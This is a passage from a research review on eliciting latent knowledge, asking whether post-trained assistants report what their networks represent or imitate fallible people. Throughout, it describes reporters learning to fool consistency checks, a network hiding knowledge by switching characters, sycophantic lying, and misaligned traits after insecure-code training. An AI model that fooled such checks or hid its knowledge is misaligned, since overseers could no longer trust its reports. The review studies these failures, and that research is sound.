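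Neither benchmark separates knowledge from a good imitation of a well-informed person. Another of their tasks comes closer. The model sees two blog posts and has to pick the one by a male author, based on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on a 100-example test, and ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. A model that had learned to answer as those annotators do would have scored about 60%. The human figure has a standard error of roughly five points, and a single, rather odd task supports only cautious conclusions.

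Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task designed to make it fail. Given pairs of poems, they defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem singles out the sun. Coherence can bring out only distinctions that are already salient in the base model.

Pre-training determines whether the natural distinction is "true" or "widely believed". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit by treating coherence as a regularizer. The more predictable a set of labels is to the base model, the fewer bits it takes to describe. A hundred labels with a probability of 0.9 each take about 15 bits, and a hundred with a probability of 0.6 take about 74. Maximising coherence is therefore a complexity penalty on answers instead of weights, measured relative to the base model. The paper recommends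 the pre-trained model as the reference because it is the best available approximation to the process that generated the data, which for a language model is people writing. Sets of common misconceptions and sets of facts can both be highly coherent by this measure. On TruthfulQA, maximising coherence favoured the facts, at least for questions whose answers somebody had published.

### Learning to look consistent

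Christiano and colleagues don't think consistency checks are enough, because a reporter can learn to pass them. In the SmartVault case, it could start from the simulator's answers, look for pairs of events that a person's way of reasoning would correlate wrongly, and adjust its answers until the correlation disappears. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to find out where the person's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to do this would be slow, but an intermediate model only slightly better than the person's would be enough. If the person's net has *N* nodes, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, running the intermediate model repeatedly still takes negligible computation compared with translating. The resulting reporter could even look more consistent than an honest one, whose answers will sometimes conflict with a person's mistaken expectations.

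They call their own argument far from watertight. If a reporter doesn't know which other cases the checker will compare with the current one, it has to prepare for a vast number of combinations, and honesty could be the easiest way to stay consistent. Hubinger doubted in 2022 that this would add much, because a reporter could imitate people on the questions they can answer and invent one consistent story for everything else. But he agreed that consistency helps somewhat, since only the imitator has to do the extra work of inventing a story.

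That last point is weaker when the reporter is an assistant, because the imitator doesn't have to invent a story. Pre-training has already given it the picture of the world that most of its training text takes for granted. This picture is coherent over a huge range of questions, and many of the checks people would think to apply come from it.

Contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If two scenes have identical footage, but one has a real diamond and the other a rigged camera, a simulator gives the same answers for both and a translator gives different ones. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a random seed. When a person watching would be 90% sure that the diamond is there, it answers "gone" in one case out of ten, and it picks those cases by some arbitrary digit in the predictor's activations.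 Its answers vary with the state, but that variation has nothing to do with whether the diamond is there.

Language models normally generate text by random sampling, so if three in ten forum users would endorse a superstition, a base model writing a forum reply will endorse it about three times in ten. Asking the same question twenty times exposes this randomness, but it doesn't expose an answer that depends on some irrelevant feature of the case, because that feature is the same each time.

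Developers could also penalise large changes in a reporter's answers between cases where the predictor's activations are close. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting up a fake screen in one second on the first and halving the time on each new attempt, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator reports a theft the first nine times and a safe diamond the tenth, whereas the translator's answers hardly change. ARC's objection is that some predictors may represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the representation only slightly but greatly changes the facts it describes. This objection is especially strong for language models, because text is made of such sentences.

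In the contest's most demanding check, developers look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "the diamond is gone". They then recompute everything that depends on the change and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense. A simulator can pass by using a small part of the state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, it imitates a person who sees the footage. When someone has altered the signal, it treats the alteration as a description of an imagined case and imitates a person reasoning about that case. A separate reporter has to find such a signal in a predictor it can't change. Post-training an assistant on this check would change the network that both contains the signal and produces the answers, so it could create a signal even if pre-training hadn't.

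## What does instruction tuning change inside the network?

How well any of these penalties works on an assistant depends on how post-training changes the network. Researchers can study this by running the same text through a base model and the assistant trained from it, then comparing the activations. They have explained the differences in three ways.

On the *readout* account, the network already has its knowledge after pre-training, and post-training changes how the network uses that knowledge to answer questions. A probe that finds facts in the base model should then work on the assistant too. The assistant should also do better on questions where the base model had the information but didn't use it.

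On the *character* account, a base model can continue text as many kinds of people would, and post-training makes it write as one of them, a helpful assistant. If so, the activation patterns that mark this character should exist before post-training, and training on one narrow behaviour should change the character's other traits.

On the *format* account, post-training mostly teaches style, such as how long answers should be and when to stop. Zhou and colleagues, who built the LIMA dataset, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It predicts that the base and tuned networks differ mainly around the markers between conversation turns and in the first words of an answer, and that accuracy and confidence hardly change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have argued for different things. Some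 stress that post-training needs few examples, others that it needs to change few weights, and others that a prompt can do the same job. The paper proposes measuring how complex a task remains once you have the base model's weights.

### Early evidence of reuse

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a network already had. Instead, the network usually learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper, that made the abilities appear to have changed. When they trained the network further on a task that needed a "wrapped" ability, the ability returned after a few training steps.

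In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the skill a model needs to say what is in box B after reading that the apple is in box A and the key is in box B. They identified the circuit, the set of network components that performs this task, and found that it was mostly the same before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. When they ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it outperformed the complete original model. Fine-tuning had improved the network's handling of information about the correct item's position.

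These studies suggest that the base model's knowledge largely survives fine-tuning, which is consistent with all three accounts. They don't show which part of that knowledge the assistant uses in its answers, and a thin wrapper could be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

### Where the network stores facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their assistants, and with versions that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France" and asked whether each was true. Then they ran the false statement again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measured

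*M* = log [*P*("TRUE") / *P*("FALSE")]

A high *M* means the replaced activation carried information about the fact. Repeating the replacement at every layer and token shows where the network handles such facts.

The maps for the Llama base model and its assistant had nearly the same overall pattern, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. However, Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, which hides small differences, and on some sets the largest difference at a single position was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

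Activations copied from the base model into the assistant almost always worked, but activations copied from the assistant into the base model often failed. Post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Du and colleagues found a direction for truth in both the base model and the Llama assistant by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the assistant's activations about as accurately as the assistant's own probe, differing by at most four percentage points on six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also flipped its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding the assistant's own direction.

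Post-training changed the model's refusal direction a lot but left its truth direction mostly unchanged. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the assistant refused 98%. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1%, whereas removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95%.

This is good evidence that an assistant still has a usable signal about whether simple statements are true. But the statements are about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, and well-informed people are right about these, so the signal may instead track what such people believe.

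### What the user believes

Asking the assistant to judge a statement also doesn't test what it does when a user has already given an opinion. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They labelled cases where the model switched to the user's answer as sycophantic lying, and compared them with cases where it kept its first answer.

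They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the assistant versions. Post-training had moved the network's representation of sycophantic answers further from its representation of other falsehoods.

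The assistants may still have a general sense of truth. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also found that a probe transferred to sycophancy with a score of 0.83 in a Gemma model when it used only the part of the activations that sycophancy and lying share. Probes trained on the full activations pick up other features, which may explain the lower scores. But when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the most general truth direction, the model performed slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The network may contain a general truth signal that doesn't affect its answers.

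*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, in Llama 3.1 8B. Some heads retrieve the answer to a question, and others carry the user's stated opinion towards the output. Both kinds existed before post-training, which left the retrieval heads almost unchanged. The average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, however, rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the assistant. This change in readout moves answers away from what the network retrieved and towards what the user believes.

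### Answers that ignore what the network represents

Laubrock (2026) makes the most direct comparison of representations with answers in *Represented but misread*. He tested six base models and their assistants on judgements with known right answers. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The texts included chat messages that students wrote for the study and never published, so no model could have seen them in training.

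Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple counts of word sequences. The models' answers did not, and often they ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Laubrock measured this with *d*′, a standard measure of how well a judge tells two things apart:

*d*′ = *z*(share of AI texts called AI) − *z*(share of human texts called AI)

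where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Post-training lowered *d*′ by an average of 0.34. For a judge who catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly accuses 20% of human ones, a drop of that size would mean catching about 75% and accusing 25%. A pilot with commercial assistants also went badly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI chat messages, and with any wording of the question they called at most 7% and 14% of their own messages AI.

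Post-training had the opposite effect on statements with a negation, such as "Seattle is not in France". Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use it in their answers, while the assistants trained from them did. The readout account predicts this. The format account doesn't easily explain it, because whether "not" reverses an answer isn't a matter of style.

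Laubrock also looked for where the change happened by building hybrid networks from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of another. For authorship, in the two models whose developers had released each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning caused the change, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, the difference was in the activations at the question after the text and no longer in those of the text itself.

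Laubrock then fine-tuned two versions of a model on the same data, adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about whether a human or an AI had written a news text to the data for one of them. These labels improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages, where the answers followed a probe he had trained on the base model's activations for news. The extra training appears to have connected the model's answers to whatever feature distinguishes AI from human writing in news, and that feature indicated the wrong author in chats.

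Something similar could happen to an assistant trained on questions that people can check. Every label in Laubrock's experiment was right, and other probes showed that the network had the information it needed for the chats. Training still produced a readout that failed outside the labelled cases. His German texts can't be shared, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on negation but not those on authorship.

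### One dictionary for two networks

Du and colleagues and Laubrock looked for properties they had chosen in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, instead searched for whatever differs between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both networks. Only a few features are active on any token, and each feature *j* has a vector for each network:

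base activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ(base) + a constant

chat activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ(chat) + a constant

Here *f*ⱼ is how active the feature is, and it is the same in both equations. To classify a feature, Minder and colleagues compare the lengths of its two vectors:

Δ = ½ [1 + (length in chat − length in base) / the longer of the two]

If the lengths are 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, Δ is about 0.98, which counts as chat-only because it is above 0.9. Equal lengths give a Δ of 0.5, which counts as shared.

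Minder and colleagues showed that most of the many chat-only features found with earlier crosscoders were artifacts of how the crosscoders were trained. A penalty on vector length could shrink a feature's vector for the base model to zero even though the base model had the feature. When they replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once, the features that came out as chat-only were mostly real. Anthropic researchers later put the share of chat-only features in this study at under 1%.

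Some of these features respond to different kinds of harmful request, and others to questions about the model's own feelings. One activates when a user says something false, which a translator and a simulator would both need to detect.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers between turns. To test how much such differences affect the output, Minder and colleagues fed modified base activations into the upper half of the chat model and compared the result with the chat model's normal output. Using the chat version of every dictionary feature closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. Using the chat model's activations only at the markers closed as much of the gap as adding the half of the features most specific to chat, or slightly more.

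The format account fits these results well, since much of the difference is at the markers and in the opening words, but a good deal of the gap remained. Minder and colleagues focused on the middle layers of small models, and their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. *Automatic or Controlled* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues that also found deeper changes. In that work, instruction tuning adjusted attention heads to pick up relationships in the instruction and rotated other internal representations towards users' tasks.

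### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give the fullest statement of the character account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their view, post-training refines one of the many characters that a base model learned to write during pre-training, and users mostly interact with that character.

In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, the account treats training examples as evidence about who is speaking. For a character *c* and examples with requests *xᵢ* and answers *yᵢ*:

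*P*(*c* | examples) ∝ *P*(*c*) × product of *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *c*)

This explains why training a model on insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who hides security holes in code is more likely to be malicious. It also explains why the effect goes away when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

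The formula also applies to ELK, where the two characters to compare are one who says what well-informed people believe and one who reports everything the network has information about. If both give every training answer the same probability, the examples don't change the odds between them. If pre-training left the first character 100 times as probable as the second, it is still 100 times as probable after a million such examples. The first probably does start out more probable, because pre-training text contains many well-informed people but nobody with all the information a language model has.

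In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, then averaged the activations for each role. The direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to ones like reviewers and consultants, and the normal assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end. They defined the assistant axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

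Lu and colleagues then pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along this axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often a religious purpose. This suggests that the axis existed before post-training, which added associations such as being an AI. Position on the axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers kept activations in the Qwen and Llama assistants from drifting too far from the assistant end of the axis, harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a bad persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

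None of this tests what the character says about things the network knows and people don't. Lu and colleagues found the axis using questions that ask for opinions, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. The space of roles also explains only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers, including any facts they state.

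Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. In one of their tests, a user says a coin flip will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly disprefers. The model continued the user's sentence with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected text written as the user, so post-training had done more than determine which character speaks in the assistant's turns.

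*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a tuned model's representations stay close to the base model's when it reads text it didn't write, but rotate into new directions when it writes its own answers. For all eight features compared, the directions in the two models had a negative similarity, from −0.06 to −0.38. For six of the eight, though, the average activations that make up the feature kept a similar arrangement relative to one another. The base model's way of representing a character therefore doesn't fully carry over to an assistant that is writing.

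Marks and colleagues describe how a network could conceal knowledge by switching characters, without any character lying. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Inspecting Bob for signs of dishonesty would not reveal the concealment, because he doesn't know what happened even though the network does. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would therefore remain.

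### What happens to confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Pre-training encourages something like this. If a text continues with a certain word in 70% of similar cases and the model gives that word a probability *p*, the average loss is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. Claiming 95% raises it to about 0.93. These are frequencies of what people write, though, and not of what is true.

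*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, including those with fewer than a billion weights, were well calibrated on nearly every test in which they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, they were underconfident. The study also compared a Mistral 7B base model with its supervised fine-tuned and preference-trained versions, and concluded that post-training can break calibration.

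In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models whether or not the prompt used the chat format, so the format doesn't explain the difference. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user gives it. It attributes overconfidence partly to how benchmarks are scored. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, which is better than admitting uncertainty.

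The internal cause of the change in confidence is still unclear. Du and colleagues found that entropy neurons, which adjust how spread out a network's predictions are without changing their order, were largely the same in base and tuned models, so they can't explain the change. But some information about uncertainty seems to survive tuning. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better-calibrated confidence from the tuned model's internal states, using signals from the base model as a guide.

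*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a related gap, in which a model may be able to state a set of probabilities but fail to produce answers in those proportions. Base models from three families were already unreliable at this. Instruction tuning made them worse, but further training a base model on programming code didn't. So an assistant's confidence is a poor guide to the evidence its network has, even when its answer is right.

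### Teaching facts the base model lacked

The example answers used in instruction tuning can contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that training on such facts makes a model state more falsehoods when it answers from memory, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced this effect. According to *PRISM* (2026), the problem grows as the network learns the unfamiliar examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

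One explanation is that these examples teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of an obscure painter about whom the base model has no information. An honest assistant would say so and might give the labelled town a probability of 0.01. Its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so training pushes it to name a town anyway. Training on this label penalises an honest report of what the network knows, even though the label is correct. This is a different problem from the labelling mistakes that favour a human simulator, and more careful labellers wouldn't fix it.

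*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests another cause, interference between new facts and stored facts about similar things. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city-like name, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that a meaningless code such as "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause these mistakes, even when the model learned many such facts. If training had taught a general habit of guessing, the codes should have caused mistakes too. Freezing some of the network's weights reduced the errors when it didn't need to learn new facts. When it did, training it to preserve its own earlier outputs reduced them.

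Fine-tuning changes what an assistant says about facts its base model had, though in some cases the facts themselves may survive. *PRISM* cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken subject-specific cues, so the model gives a generic, plausible answer even though it has encoded the right one.

### How the three accounts fare

| Finding | Readout | Character | Format |
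|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of facts and directions for truth carry over | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Answers start to use "not", or get worse at recognising AI text | Fits | Says little | Against |
| The user's opinion has more influence | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Differences concentrate at turn markers and opening words | Says little | Says little | Fits |
| Narrow training changes broad traits | Says little | Fits | Against |
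| Calibration gets worse | Fits in part | Says little | Against |
| New facts cause errors about old ones | Against, if stored facts change | Says little | Against |

The format account describes much of the difference, but it is incomplete because post-training also changes judgements and confidence. The readout account best explains how knowledge reaches answers, and the character account best explains how training on one thing affects others. These two accounts are compatible, since adopting a character could be one way a network selects which of its information to use.

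If post-training creates a new readout, the assistant could be a direct translator, but only if the readout takes its answers from the network's representation of the facts on every question, including those nobody can label. If post-training selects a character, the assistant is a human simulator by default, because it says what that character would believe. It would become a translator only if the character's beliefs included everything the network knows. If post-training changes only style, the assistant still chooses content as the base model does, by predicting what people write.

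The evidence so far suggests that the readout is accurate on some questions but not on others. On simple statements of fact, the tuned model's answers draw on a signal that tracks the truth. When a user disagrees, its answers rely more on the user's opinion than the base model's answers did. In Laubrock's chats, where the readout had been set using correct labels from another kind of text, the network had the right information but the answers contradicted it.

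## Does an assistant taught by fallible people copy their mistakes?

Laubrock's training labels were all correct, but the model still gave wrong answers on a different kind of text. Labels written by people also contain mistakes, and training on them can fail in two ways. In *error copying*, the model learns to repeat mistakes in its labels. In *hidden imitation*, every label is correct, but the model learns to answer as the labellers would, so it fails on questions they would get wrong. Error copying is easier to produce and study because a wrong label penalises a direct translator but not a human simulator. Researchers can train a student model on flawed labels and grade it against correct answers. To test for hidden imitation, they need to train on correct labels and then ask questions that would have misled the labellers.

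### A small model as the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of error copying, using a small language model in place of a fallible person. They fine-tuned this teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure the best it could do. If the student does better than its teacher, it must have drawn on something it learned in pre-training.

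Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment on recognising objects in photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image model from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. The students were probes on larger networks that had learned from images without labels. The best student reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. Its PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

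The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pre-training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, up to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through a chain of models of increasing size |
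| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | More pre-training on the same kind of text |

Students almost always did better than their teachers. Their results were weakest on the task closest to ordinary post-training, which used OpenAI's preference data for training ChatGPT reward models. In chess, students with much weaker teachers sometimes played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so poor labels can hide an ability the network already has.

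### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which indicates copying. Suppose the teacher answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student gives the same answer on 54 of those and on 28 of the 40 that the teacher gets wrong. The student then gets 54 + 12 = 66 questions right and agrees with the teacher on 82. If its mistakes were unrelated to the teacher's, a student with that accuracy would agree on only about 53.

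Copying also grew during training. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once, so memorising individual labels can't explain the fall. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but developers can't find the peak without the correct answers.

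To discourage copying, the researchers added a regularizer that rewards the student for trusting its own answer. In effect, it replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's probability + *α* × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the student gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.3, plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. The alternative is to mix the teacher's label with the student's own view, rounded to 1, and give the student's view a weight of *α*. With *α* at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its own view. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

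Like consistency training, the confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, including popular mistakes. It helps reduce error copying, but it can't distinguish a translator from a simulator whose answers the student already favours.

### Changing the whole network or only reading it

The same study compared a separate reporter with a small-scale version of an assistant. On a subset of the language benchmarks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the frozen student averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network on correct labels gave 82%. A probe trained with correct labels on a network already fine-tuned on the teacher's flawed labels reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between the other two.

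Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read from the network's activations, even though its answers still reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes. Post-training an assistant might similarly make its knowledge easier to read from its activations than from its answers. But the probe that reached 78% accuracy needed correct labels, and we don't have those for the questions that matter most.

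Burns and colleagues tried to limit how much fine-tuning changed the student, using stronger weight decay, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and adapters of various ranks. They found no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning, though they didn't tune each method fully. They suggest that such limits could matter more when the student can fit the teacher's mistakes well, which their students mostly couldn't.

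### Why a person's mistakes may be easier to copy

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This may not hold for human teachers, because Burns and colleagues doubt that people's mistakes are as hard to copy as a small model's. Pre-training gives a large language model a lot of practice at predicting people's errors but none at predicting a smaller network's.

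How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes can depend on the kind of mistakes. One experiment varied the mistakes but kept the teacher's accuracy the same. When the wrong labels were random, the student averaged them out and was far more accurate than its labels. When the teacher was a probe on some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce it exactly, the student hardly improved on it.

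In the most extreme version, they added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student's ability to answer the questions hadn't changed, but it could now fit every label with a much simpler rule, which was to repeat the stated opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. This is close to the shared-weights problem, in which a network can imitate people just by using something it already contains.

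The answers to many benchmark questions are probably in the pre-training data in some form, written by people who knew them. A student could therefore beat its teacher by imitating a well-informed person. The photograph experiment avoids this problem because its students saw no labels in pre-training, and they still recovered between 42% and 58% of the gap. However, its teacher was another network, not a person.

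### Correct labels on easy questions

An experiment in an appendix to the same paper comes closer to testing hidden imitation. The researchers fine-tuned models on chess puzzles that human players find easy, always with the correct move as the label, and tested them on puzzles that human players find hard. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

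A model that had learned to play like a weak player would fail in this way, solving the easy puzzles and missing the hard ones. But the models may also have failed because easy puzzles teach too little about hard ones. Comparing the models' wrong moves with those that weak players choose could separate these explanations, but the appendix doesn't report such a comparison.

On the language benchmarks, training on harder examples generally gave better results than training on the same number of easier ones, even though all the labels were correct. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well anyway. These results show that correct labels don't guarantee good answers on harder questions, but not that imitation is the reason.

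### Later work on weak teachers

Theoretical work has since tried to explain why students outperform their teachers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises results in which the gain appears when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and grows with the misfit between the two. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, and advises against training for too long. A perfect simulator of its teacher never disagrees with it, so this result does not guarantee any improvement in the case that worries Christiano and colleagues.

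*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations give the student more capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. It then studies a student that has the same kind of model as its teacher and trains until it converges. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematic bias, where a teacher relies on an irrelevant feature that correlates with the answer, and notes that earlier work generally assumed clean data. Systematic bias is the more realistic model of human error, because people who share a misconception make the same mistake.

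Other researchers try to choose better labels. Burns and colleagues had trained only on the labels their teacher was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which labels are right from the teacher's internal activations, trains the student on those, and then uses the student as the next teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the strong model already knows the answer.

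In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production.

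The copies of Claude had access to a server that graded their attempts. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks. A developer working on questions that nobody can answer has no such grader, so a high PGR partly reflects help that the developer would not have.

### Sycophancy

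Users often give their own view of the answer when they ask a question, although ordinary post-training doesn't add a teacher's view to every question. A sycophantic assistant abandons a correct answer to agree with the user, so it acts like a simulator of that user. Anyone who knows the right answer can detect this sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of text generation. In the preference data that developers train on, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A model trained on such preferences would copy errors already in its training signal.

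Later studies disagreed about whether preference training is the origin. Some found sycophancy in base models, and others found almost none there. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to the usual measure, which is how often an answer changes. That depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer before. They separate the two with

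gap = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

and define the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, a gap of 1.10. Its assistant gives them 0.95 and 0.02, a gap of 3.86. A push of 1.5 changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's, though the suggestion influenced both equally.

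Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They traced two behaviours to different stages of training. All the base models already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from someone who admits to being usually wrong. Post-training changed the strength of this effect but not the ranking of the sources. However, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base model did.

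Some of the post-trained versions had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause of giving in. Deference to a claim in the prompt can't come from post-training labels at all, because the models already show it before post-training. It is a habit learned from predicting text, and it makes sense for text in which professors are usually right. Correct labels would remove it only if the training examples included users who were wrong. Otherwise, a model that defers to the user would match every label, which is hidden imitation.

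When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models switched away from high-probability answers as often as low-probability ones. A direct translator should be harder to persuade when the network has strong evidence, but these answers followed the objection and depended little on how sure the network had been. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently, and multiple-choice probabilities capture only part of a conversation.

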